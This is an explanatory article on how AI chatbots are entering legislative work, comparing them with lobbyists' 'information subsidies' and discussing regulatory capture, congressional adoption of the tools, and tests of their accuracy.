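# AI advisors to legislators: information subsidies, influence on votes and the risk of quiet capture

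## Who advises legislators, and how AI tools joined them

An AI advisor is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a legislator or an aide uses for research, summaries, policy options, talking points or drafts. Staff in the US Congress began trying these models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2026 both chambers had approved several for official work. Legislators had long relied on other people to do most of their reading and writing. Starting from this reliance, some observers fear that AI advice could skew what legislatures do, while others hope it could free legislators from lobbyists.

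### The people around a member

Members of the House and Senate hire personal staff. Legislative assistants each follow several policy areas, write memos and recommend votes, while other aides answer constituents' mail or write speeches and press releases. Committee staff work for the chair or the senior member of the minority party. They tend to know one subject well, and they plan hearings, suggest witnesses and write much of the text the committee considers. Congress also funds nonpartisan agencies that serve members of both parties.

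| Adviser | Answers to | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal staff | The member | Memos, vote recommendations, letters, speeches |
| Committee staff | The chair or the senior minority member | Hearing plans, witness lists, bill text, committee reports |
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | Congress, through the Library of Congress | Research reports, bill summaries, confidential answers to members' questions |
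| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Congress | Estimates of what bills would cost |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | Both chambers | Estimates of what tax bills would raise or lose |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Audits of federal programmes |
| Offices of the Legislative Counsel | Their own chamber | The legal wording of bills and amendments |
| Lobbyists | Their clients | Policy information, political intelligence, labour |

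Lobbyists are the only advisers in the table paid by someone outside Congress. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) puts interest groups' spending on lobbying Congress at more than a billion dollars a year. Many lobbyists once worked in the offices they now visit, and they usually stick to a few issues. A classic 1963 study of trade policy by Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that they acted mostly as "service bureaus" for members who already agreed with them. Hall and Deardorff built on that finding with a theory that treats a member and staff as a small enterprise always short of time, information and labour. They call the lobbyist's contribution a legislative subsidy, a gift of policy information, political intelligence and labour that lets the enterprise do more. Members also get advice from committee reports, party whips, colleagues and White House staff, so a lobbyist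 or a chatbot is rarely their only source.

The mix of advisers varies with legislative capacity, meaning a legislature's own staff, time and expertise. South Dakota's constitution limits the regular session to 40 legislative days. Members have no full-time personal staff and share a small nonpartisan research and drafting office. A senator in that position reads bills alone, or asks a colleague, an agency official or a lobbyist.

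In Britain, ministers introduce most of the bills that pass, and government lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel write them. An ordinary MP has a handful of staff, and the House of Commons Library answers research questions for members of every party. Outsiders who want to shape the wording of a law therefore do better to approach a ministry than an MP's office, and an AI tool used by civil servants may matter more than one used by MPs.

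### Subsidy, influence and capture

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy popularised the term information subsidy in *Beyond agenda setting* (1982). It means research, analysis or text that a decision-maker gets free or cheaply from someone with an interest in how it is used. The supplier pays to find and prepare the material, and a busy office tends to use whatever takes the least time and money. A railway association's brief on a rail-safety bill is an information subsidy even if every figure in it is right. In *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, Gandy later remarked that researchers had applied the idea mainly to the media, although it was meant for public policy as a whole.

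Whether a chatbot's answer counts as an information subsidy depends on the subject. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have large stakes in bills on AI, copyright and competition, but hardly any in a bill on milk prices. An aide who asks Copilot about milk prices is therefore just using a reference tool.

Capture is a much stronger claim than influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it for regulation, "in law or application", that is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They allow that a union or an activist group could do the capturing too. Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, do three things:

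1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few accusations of regulatory capture come with proof that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railways' view. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

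They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an interest group reduces the benefits of a law, but the public is still better off than with no law at all. Under strong capture, the public would do better to repeal the law or start again. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

Ordinary influence, unlike capture, does not have to harm anyone. Suppose an insurer's lobbyist shows an aide that an amendment would accidentally cancel thousands of existing policies, and the member drops it. The advice changed the decision, and both the insurer and the policyholders gained. Even if the policyholders had lost, one amendment would not establish the consistent pattern that capture requires.

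Capture is harder to identify in a legislature than in an agency. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. That standard is usable for an agency, but legislators write the statutes, so a critic of a legislature needs a different one. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but both are contestable.

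The other difficulty is intent. A model might lean towards lighter rules for insurers because much of its training text did. If aides in fifty offices take up its suggestions, the law drifts the insurers' way. On Carpenter and Moss's definition this is not capture, since no insurer intended it or did it. The right word is tilt, meaning a consistent tendency of advice to favour one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss some real capture, and they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. For AI advice the omission could be serious, because a tilt that nobody noticed can do the public the same harm as a planned one, but only the planned one would count as capture.

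The word "quiet" comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, whose *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. A takeover can cost thousands of jobs, yet voters seldom follow the rules that govern it, and parties and legislatures mostly stay out of the issue. Organised managers shaped the rules instead, through superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise. In Culpepper's account, these mattered more than campaign donations. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, he defines political salience as an issue's importance to the average voter, relative to other issues. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his general claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

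Quiet capture is capture through routine advice on matters that few people watch, without open pressure or payment. Congress handles many such matters, down to single clauses in spending bills. However, in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, Simstich (2025) notes that officials' specialist knowledge also matters most on low-salience issues and can help them resist business pressure. By the same reasoning, a legislature with its own experts has some protection on issues the public is not watching.

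### What Congress has cleared

In March 2026 the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers, approved three chatbots for use with Senate data: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. 404 Media published the full notice to staff in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. Every Senate employee could use Copilot Chat free immediately, and each would also get one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The office suggested using Copilot to write and edit documents, prepare summaries, talking points and briefing papers, and do research and analysis, which together make up much of a junior legislative assistant's job.

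The March approvals mainly changed what data staff could put into the tools. In 2023 the Senate had allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 it adopted a framework with separate tiers for non-sensitive and official data. The March approvals were the first in the official-data tier. Copilot Chat still has access only to what a user puts into the prompt, and does not search Senate email or shared folders on its own. A month after those approvals, the Sergeant at Arms told a subcommittee that her staff were assessing about 40 more AI tools and that she wanted $2.8 million for licences, as Roll Call reported in *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

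The House has cleared Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but the Senate has not cleared Claude. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reprinted early House guidance that told offices to keep drafts of bills and speeches out of AI tools. A September 2024 policy let staff use AI for internal, non-sensitive work and required a manager's approval for talking points or letters to constituents, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

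In the summer of 2025 the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and offices could sign up for them from January 2026. About half were in use by August 2026, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer and based on interviews with more than two dozen members and aides. House officials have since extended the deal.

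The roughly 3,000 active licences are a poor measure of how much staff use AI. Several aides in the same story worked mainly with Claude or ChatGPT, and a former senior Republican staffer said his office had subscribed to both and let people use them as they liked. But Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said in an interview that some members had banned AI outright and that many staffers had never written a prompt (Tews, 2026, *Can Congress Use AI?*).

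Congress's own research agencies have moved more slowly than its offices. In March 2026, the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million to build an AI platform for the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and others (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026). CRS has tested AI for summarizing bills for years and still has thousands of bills without summaries. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) blamed the backlog on the Library's insistence that CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation, a standard that no AI system can meet. An aide may therefore be able to get a summary of a new bill from a chatbot but not from CRS. Some parliaments abroad have started with narrower tools. Wilson (2025) told a House committee that Estonia launched a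 pilot in late 2023 to develop two AI assistants for searching legislation.

### What staff and members do with it

Members of Congress often describe using AI tools to look things up. During a hearing in April 2026, Senator Angus King of Maine used Claude on his phone to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. He told Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, that he found it very useful for data and was careful with its analysis. While working on a housing bill that later passed, Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes.

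Other uses are closer to a decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's story describes a House subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write members' questions for them. A Republican aide there uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. A Democratic office has been exploring whether a model fed with the member's past statements could write in the member's voice. Nobody at a hearing can tell that a better witness was never invited, whereas an energy secretary can correct a wrong figure about wind power on the spot.

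Roll Call reports that Zachary Florman, communications director for a California Democrat, used his spare time and his own Gemini subscription to build a bot that tracks bills on their way to the House floor. For each bill, it produces a summary, arguments for and against, and page numbers so that readers can check it. Friends in other offices asked for access, so he turned it into a website. The tool is useful, but it also means that the instructions one person wrote, and the model he happened to pay for, now shape the first description of a bill that staff in several offices read.

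The public mostly learns of such uses when an aide talks to a reporter or makes a mistake. In the summer of 2026, members filed hundreds of amendments to the annual defence bill. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted one with a summary whose first line was garbled text ending in a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had copied a chatbot's answer into the public record. "Not a shocker," Luna wrote when a screenshot spread online. "Most staff use it." She later told The Washington Post that there was nothing illegal about it, and House rules did not forbid it either. If the staffer had deleted that line, nobody outside the office would have known. The episode shows how an AI-written summary can enter the record, but not how many others have done so.

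State legislators can rely on AI tools more heavily than members of Congress do, because they have fewer staff. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and drafting legislation. In Congress, several aides and a lawyer in the Legislative Counsel's office would do this work, and any of them might catch a slanted summary or a loose definition. Many state legislatures also have no rules on AI.

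*Who Uses AI in Congress?*, by Decker, is the widest attempt to measure AI writing in Congress. Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written prose. Pangram marked about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, and 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written statements that members insert in the Record, often to congratulate a constituent. Decker then had Claude rate the ideology of each text. AI-written remarks were more socially progressive in both parties, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker found no such shift in substantive bills and concluded that there was so far no reason to worry about AI influencing legislation.

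The method can't fully support that conclusion. Decker calls the work a first pass and has already withdrawn one finding, on whether staff carry their AI habits from office to office. The larger problem is that a detector picks up only wording. If an aide asked a chatbot for three ways to regulate drone imports and took one to the Legislative Counsel, a lawyer there would write the bill, and Pangram would count it as human-written even though the idea came from a chatbot.

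## The view that advice helps legislators do more of what they already want

An aide who asks a chatbot for ways to regulate drone imports probably works for a member who already wants to regulate them. On one view of lobbying, most outside help to legislators likewise advances the goals they already have without changing those goals. If the same is true of AI advisors, they will affect which issues an office finds time for much more than how its member votes.

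### Why lobbyists visit their friends

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. They avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided. Hall and Deardorff found this puzzling because the two leading theories of lobbying implied that these experienced, well-paid people were wasting their effort.

One theory treats lobbying as an exchange of campaign money for legislators' votes. This doesn't easily explain why political action committees, through which American groups donate to candidates, give most to members who would have voted their way without the money. The typical donation was also oddly small, at well under $1,000, and a study of farm bills implied that an extra $180 could win a vote in 1985. No court would enforce such a bargain. Groups with no money to donate, such as the Center for Science in the Public Interest, also still get meetings.

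The other theory treats lobbying as persuasion. Lobbyists know things that legislators don't, about what voters think or what a policy would do, and they use this knowledge to change minds. Since lobbyists have a motive to distort the truth, theorists ask when a legislator should believe them. Their models predict that lobbyists will concentrate on members who are undecided or nearly so. Some models also allow for lobbying weak allies to counter the other side, but they still predict almost no attention for the firmest allies. In practice, those allies get a great deal. Hall and Deardorff also wondered why a member who only had to choose between yes and no would want the long reports that lobbyists supply.

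### Help as a subsidy

In Hall and Deardorff's own theory, a legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, and has to write bills, offer amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues to make progress on any of them. Voting takes little effort, but this other work takes staff time, which is limited, so work on one issue comes at the expense of another. Short-staffed legislatures seem to rely more on outsiders. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes research on state bills which found that the legislatures with fewer resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists.

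The theory uses the textbook economics diagram of a household's shopping choices. One axis measures progress on the lobbyist's issue and the other measures progress on everything else. A budget line shows the combinations that the office can reach with its time and knowledge, and the legislator picks the point on the line that she likes best. A subsidy moves the line without changing her preferences, whereas a bribe or a good argument would change which point she likes best.

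The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on its terms. Under a simple grant, the lobbyist gives a fixed amount of help whatever the office does, such as material for a speech the member had already decided to make. The office can spend the time it saves on something else. Under a matching grant, the help grows with the office's own effort. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the member likes it, and an assistant drops other work to develop it with the lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff consider the matching grant more realistic because only a member can introduce the amendment and bargain with colleagues over it.

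They drew several predictions from this:

- Lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, since those offices put the largest share of any extra time into the shared cause.
- They will leave opponents alone, because nobody can subtract hours from an office, "short of, say, kidnapping the staff".
- Among equally keen allies they will pick the most productive, such as committee chairs.
- Lobbying will make allies work harder on the issue.
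- Groups with expertise but no campaign money will still be welcome.

Hall and Deardorff did expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a member's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They thought these conditions seldom occur together.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours and splits them evenly between a national rail-safety bill and a failing levee in the legislator's district. A rail workers' union that supports the bill offers 20 hours of free research, usable only on rail safety.

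If the offer is unconditional, the office now has 120 hours. Hall and Deardorff assume that an office with more resources expands its work on every issue in proportion, so this one will want 60 hours on each. It lets the union do 20 of the 60 rail hours and moves 10 of its own to the levee, so half of the union's help ends up going to the levee. The office would have moved only 4 hours if it had been spending 80 on rail, and 16 if it had been spending 20. A lobbyist therefore prefers the ally who already spends the largest share of time on the lobbyist's issue.

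If the union matches the office's own work, the result depends on how readily the legislator gives up progress on one issue for progress on the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A legislator with a low σ wants both issues to advance together, while one with a high σ shifts towards whichever has become cheaper. For an office that starts with an even split, Hall and Deardorff's equations give

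hours on rail ÷ hours on levee = (r × (1 + m))^(σ − 1)

where m is the number of hours the union adds for each office hour, and r is how much an office hour on rail achieves compared with before.

Now suppose the union withdraws and the office gets an AI advisor. The advisor halves the time the office needs for rail safety work, because it can draw on decades of published reports and hearings, so r rises from 1 to 2. It doesn't speed up work on the levee, because most of the facts are in a county engineer's files. In the equation, doubling r has the same effect as a lobbyist who adds an hour of work for every hour the office spends.

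| Help | Office hours on rail | Work done on rail | Office hours on levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 unconditional hours | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 matched hours, σ = 0.5 | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| 20 matched hours, σ = 2 | 57 | 77 | 43 |
| AI advisor, σ = 0.5 | 41 | 83 | 59 |
| AI advisor, σ = 2 | 67 | 133 | 33 |

The third column measures work by the hours the office would have needed to do it alone. For any given σ, the legislator's preferences are the same with and without help. Help always increases the work done on rail safety, but it may increase or reduce the work done on the levee. In the last row, the office takes a third of its time away from the levee, although the member cares about it as much as before and no lobbyist has contacted the office. Real offices could behave like either AI row, and it is hard to tell which because σ is hard to observe. Hall and Deardorff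 supposed that only lobbyists who worked closely and repeatedly with a legislator could estimate it.

### Which bills move

On this view, an AI advisor helps members do more to pursue the aims they already have. A member who favours stricter rail rules introduces a bill that would otherwise have remained an idea, and votes on other members' rail bills as before. Hall and Deardorff warned that a study relating votes to lobbying contacts would underestimate how much lobbying matters, and a study of AI advice that measured only votes would have the same flaw. A better test would be whether offices that adopt AI tools introduce more bills and amendments on heavily documented subjects and fewer on local ones.

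Hall and Deardorff point out that when a staffer drops something to help with a lobbyist's project, the dropped item is far down a long list, and neither the staffer nor the member is likely to know which one it was. They conclude that representation can become less equal without any legislator doing anything wrong. Lobbying gives an advantage to groups that can pay for it, while a general-purpose chatbot would give one to subjects that people have written a lot about. The same tool would also help committee chairs more than newcomers, because doubling what someone achieves in an hour adds more when they already achieve a lot.

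Legislators' offices share some of their resources, which complicates this view. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts for every member, and chatbots have added to its work. Its lawyers may spend longer repairing AI-written bill text than starting from scratch would have taken, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), which discusses reporting by Politico. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI would miss nuances such as whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Requests to the office were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying' AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress*, though that figure does not separate AI from other causes. When a chatbot saves one member's office an hour, a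 House lawyer may therefore have to spend more than an hour fixing the text, leaving less time for other members' bills.

### Does lobbying really work this way?

The closest test of the theory concerns oversight, which means questioning and criticising government agencies. Members have little reason to bother with it unless someone makes it easy, because voters rarely notice it and doing it well takes technical knowledge. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, studied a fight over stricter federal limits on smog and soot, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in late 1996. They interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists and asked how often each had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the rule in letters and hearings. To tell allies from opponents, they used private ratings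 of the members that the health and environmental groups had made more than a month before lobbying began.

Both sides mostly lobbied their allies. Industry lobbyists contacted allies more than three times as often as uncommitted members, and almost six times as often as opponents. Allies with more contacts argued their side more often. Hall and Miler estimated that a member friendly to the health and environmental side would make about one argument for the rule with no contacts from that side, and almost four with 30 contacts. Industry's allies made about ten more arguments against the rule after 80 contacts than after none. Lobbying undecided or hostile members had no detectable effect, nor did industry's campaign donations, which reached $153,000 for one member.

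Lobbyists said in the interviews that they drafted questions for hearings, and one recalled "panic calls" from young staffers who needed questions just before a hearing. An aide in that position can now ask a chatbot for them.

These results fit the subsidy theory well, but they come from one unusually prominent fight. Hall and Miler tested whether lobbyists had sought out members who were going to speak up anyway and found no sign of it, though 51 members is a small sample for such a test. Industry had about twice as many contacts as its opponents but still lost when President Clinton approved the stricter limits in June 1997.

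Tariffs offer evidence on how far lobbyists' help with one cause also benefits others. In *Protection by Covariance*, Serlin and You (2026) model a tariff as a weighted average of what each district would choose, with lobbying adding to the weight of the legislators who receive it. In this model, an industry benefits from sharing districts with other industries that lobby, even if it lobbies little itself. In US data from 1989 to 2016, industries with more such neighbours did have higher tariffs. Serlin and You also found that legislators whose local industries wanted many bills suspending tariffs on single products sponsored more of these bills for other industries too. They read this as a sign that lobbyists' help frees time for other work, as the unconditional grant did for the levee. But these legislators may have sponsored more bills because learning to file one tariff bill made the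 next one easier.

### When policymakers invite the subsidy

Hall and Deardorff's legislator takes whatever help arrives, but the policymaker in Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2018) plans for it. This policymaker must choose between the status quo and a reform that a lobby wants. Finding out whether the reform is a good idea and carrying it out both take resources. The lobby can supply research at the start, or wait and contribute resources to carrying out the reform if the policymaker decides in favour.

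A shortage of money can make such a policymaker investigate more. In Ellis and Groll's formulas, suppose that choosing correctly is worth 10 to her, the reform costs 2, and a study costs 1 and is right 80% of the time. With ample funds, she will pay for the study if she thinks the reform has a 39% to 77% chance of being right. Outside that range, the study is too unlikely to change her decision to be worth buying.

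Now suppose she has only 2.5, which is not enough for both the study and the reform. If the study favours reform, the lobby will pay the missing 0.5, provided the reform is worth that much to it. She therefore orders the study over a wider range, from 36% to 80%, knowing that spending her own budget on research can lead the lobby to pay for part of the reform.

The lobby can be just as strategic. When a policymaker already leans its way but would want a study before deciding, the lobby may deliberately use up its budget on weak research. She then cannot count on its help after a study, so she decides without one.

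Ellis and Groll's account weakens the claim that subsidies leave minds unchanged. Their policymaker wants the right policy throughout, but she may begin by doubting the reform and end by backing it because outside help gave her the means to find out more. A researcher who saw only the payment and her new position might mistake the payment for a bribe. Lobbyists also help legislators who are not obvious allies. Ellis and Groll recount that lobbyists working for the drug company Genentech gave talking points to 42 House members, split equally between the parties, who entered them in the Congressional Record almost unchanged.

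An AI advisor changes the policymaker's calculation mainly by making studies cheaper. If the study in the example cost 0.2 instead of 1, a policymaker with ample funds would order it whenever she put the chance between 30% and 84%. This assumes that the cheaper study is still right 80% of the time and that she knows this. The chatbot would be available whichever way the study came out, unlike the lobby's contribution.

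### Where the comparison with lobbyists fails

Unlike a lobbyist, who chooses whom to help, a general-purpose chatbot is open to everyone. The union would never lend its researchers to a member trying to kill the rail-safety bill, but that member's staff can use Copilot or ChatGPT as easily as the sponsor's staff. If both sides gain equally, much of the extra effort may cancel out, leaving more amendments and speeches but much the same law. Offices that use the tools heavily would still gain an advantage over those that don't. In the Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Republican press secretary whose office limits AI called this unfair and said her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with the tools. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that lobbyists, like state lawmakers, use AI transcripts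 of hearings to follow hundreds of bills at once.

Some AI tools are built to help one political side. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool called the Byrd Bot. The tool is named after a Senate rule on what budget bills may contain. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), it was meant to help Republicans write text that complies with the rule and head off Democratic challenges. Such a tool is much closer to a lobbyist's subsidy than a general chatbot is.

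A chatbot also lacks much of what Hall and Deardorff call political intelligence, such as which colleagues are wavering and what would satisfy them. Lobbyists learn this by talking to people, and staff can give a chatbot some of it. One Republican aide gave Claude years of text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, but this only organised information he already had.

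The theory's reasons for expecting honest advice don't apply to chatbots either. Hall and Deardorff argue that a lobbyist has little reason to mislead an ally, and that legislators can tell who their allies are because groups state their positions in public and a lobbyist caught lying loses access. A member knows what the rail union wants and can choose whether to work with it. A chatbot has no declared position on rail safety, so if its answers are biased, the member can't allow for that in the same way.

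The comparison with lobbying is weakest when a member has no firm view. Lobbyists seldom subsidise such members, because the help might be wasted, but a member can consult a chatbot on any subject at no extra cost. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks with ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. "It's kind of like you can sit there and talk to an expert," he said. A member who asks in order to form an opinion has no settled preference for the advice to amplify, and the answer may help create one.

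## The case that AI makes legislators less dependent on lobbyists

A member who asks a chatbot about Medicare might otherwise have asked a lobbyist, and optimists about AI in legislatures think the chatbot is the better choice. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives, uses AI during committee hearings to check what lobbyists tell her. "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies," she said in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, said that research that used to take him hours now takes minutes. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, 44% of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024.

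Optimists argue that because legislatures are short of staff and expertise, members often see the facts that lobbyists' clients want them to see. An AI advisor can do much of the same research for almost nothing, and on most bills it doesn't represent a client. A member with an AI advisor can turn down some of the lobbyists' help and check the rest.

*Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (Brennan Center, 2024), co-written by POPVOX Foundation co-founder Marci Harris, argues that AI "could help level the playing field" between Congress and outside interests. It also warns that lobbyists will pull further ahead if Congress is slow to adopt the tools. The paper quotes a former aide who often had only enough time before a vote to Google the bill's topic and look for credible sources, so a chatbot would have replaced a hurried search rather than a careful memo.

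Three researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa expect large language models to help policymakers collect and compare more text than a team could read, and to write good first drafts (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, 2026). They also warn that policymakers may lose skills they stop practising, and advise institutions to stay able to do the work without a model.

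### How Congress lost its own experts

Congress used to employ more people who could check a lobbyist's claims. After Republicans won the House in 1994, the new majority under Newt Gingrich cut committee staff by a third. It also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised both chambers on science and technology since the early 1970s. Committee chairs requested most of the office's studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 reports and other papers, which set out options without recommending any. Critics called the reports slow and sometimes biased, and said other agencies could do the same work.

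The office cost $22 million in its last full year. A senator's attempt to save it failed by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). It closed in September 1995, with 143 full-time staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". Without one, they rely more on briefings from companies and lobbyists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a technology assessment team in 2019 and has since expanded it from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar called it "better than nothing". But in April 2026 the head of the GAO said the agency would have to keep shrinking its workforce even if Congress granted the 5.9% budget increase she had requested, according to Roll Call's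 *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026).

Members' own offices also came to spend a smaller share of their budgets on policy staff. Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, matched House payroll records for 120,000 personal staff between 1993 and 2014 with a commercial directory that lists which aides handle which policies. The median office's spending on legislative staff fell from a peak of 27.1% of its allowance in 1995–96 to 18.3% in 2013–14. The dollar amounts were close, at about $231,000 and $226,000, because allowances had grown in between. But when Congress cut allowances after 2010, offices took much of the money from policy work, and the median office's spending on legislative staff fell by nearly $90,000 from its 2009–10 peak.

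These figures support the optimists' first premise, but the proposed explanation for them is a problem for the rest of the argument. Crosson and colleagues found the same decline in both parties, and among long-serving members as well as new ones. They attribute it to party leaders now writing most major bills, and to close contests for control of the House, which make re-election work more valuable. A senior Democratic aide told interviewers about an office that lost one staffer in Washington and another in the district and could afford to replace only one. It hired in the district, although the member held a safe seat.

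If members have chosen to spend less on policy, they may also use the time AI saves for other work, such as press releases. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress*, an early essay in favour of trying the tools, acknowledges that they "won't fix the myriad causes of congressional dysfunction". Optimists can answer that making analysis easier to get matters even to a member with little interest in policy. An office that would never hire someone to give a second opinion on a lobbyist's figures may still ask for one when it takes two minutes.

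### Checking on an executive that uses AI

Congress also depends on outsiders other than lobbyists. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees judged scientific programmes on the testimony of "the very scientists who have conceived the program". During the 1972 debate on the Office of Technology Assessment, Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". These complaints helped persuade Congress to create the office.

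Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation makes a similar argument about AI. Wilson told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that Congress oversees agencies that are deploying AI at scale and "cannot do that work from a position of institutional dependency". Most of Congress's support agencies have no innovation office or shared AI programme like those in the executive branch, and House security reviews of new software can take more than a year. Wilson asked for $1 million for a six-person office to train House staff, and $650,000 for eight support agencies to each try out and compare at least two AI tools.

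In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court added to Congress's work by telling judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which puts pressure on Congress to write clearer ones. Noveck (2025) told a House panel that the ruling had shifted responsibility from agency specialists to already stretched congressional offices, and that Congress "simply does not have the staff, time, or analytical capacity" for its constitutional role.

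AI could help a committee aide get through an agency's 600-page report before a hearing. It would be less useful for finding out what the agency left out, because that takes unpublished documents or an official willing to talk. The oversight argument therefore supports giving staff AI tools, but it gives little reason to think the tools could replace investigators at the GAO.

### What happened when people tested the tools

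The case also depends on whether chatbots can do the work. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick of George Mason University tried ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys weapons and other goods. They asked the models to analyse earlier defence reforms, predict legal challenges, gather research and draft notes. A panel of experts, some from the Senate Armed Services Committee, then reviewed the output.

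George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* reports that a panel often found the models' summaries and historical comparisons helpful. The models wrote less persuasively than human drafters, were worse at predicting how interested parties would react, and could not always explain the gaps in their knowledge. The panel also worried that staff would come to favor small adjustments over bold reforms, because AI is so good at refining what already exists.

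One bill and one panel can't establish how reliable the tools are, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is plausible. The models did best at background research, which makes up much of the free help lobbyists provide. They did worst at judging who would fight the bill and why, so a member would still have a reason to talk to lobbyists.

The Congressional Research Service got much worse results when it had six models summarise about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that members were "stunned". Donfried advised them to bring their questions to her staff first.

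The result weakens the optimists' case, but less than the figure suggests. Some of the tests began around 2024, with models much weaker than those staff use now, and the service plans to compare five newer tools in fiscal year 2027. The service also holds summaries to the standard of an official publication. An aide who needs to know by noon whether a bill affects rural hospitals can use a summary that falls short of that standard, provided someone checks the answer before the member relies on it.

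Some offices have started using AI without waiting for the research service. At the same hearing the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool built by the staff of Representative Keith Self of Texas. It summarises new bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a statement of each bill's regulatory impact, for less than a dollar per analysis. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* includes the price but no error rate. In South Dakota, Representative Kent Roe sometimes runs the same prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer, The Economist reported. Repetition will expose errors that vary between answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

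### Flawed drafts and the lawyers who fix them

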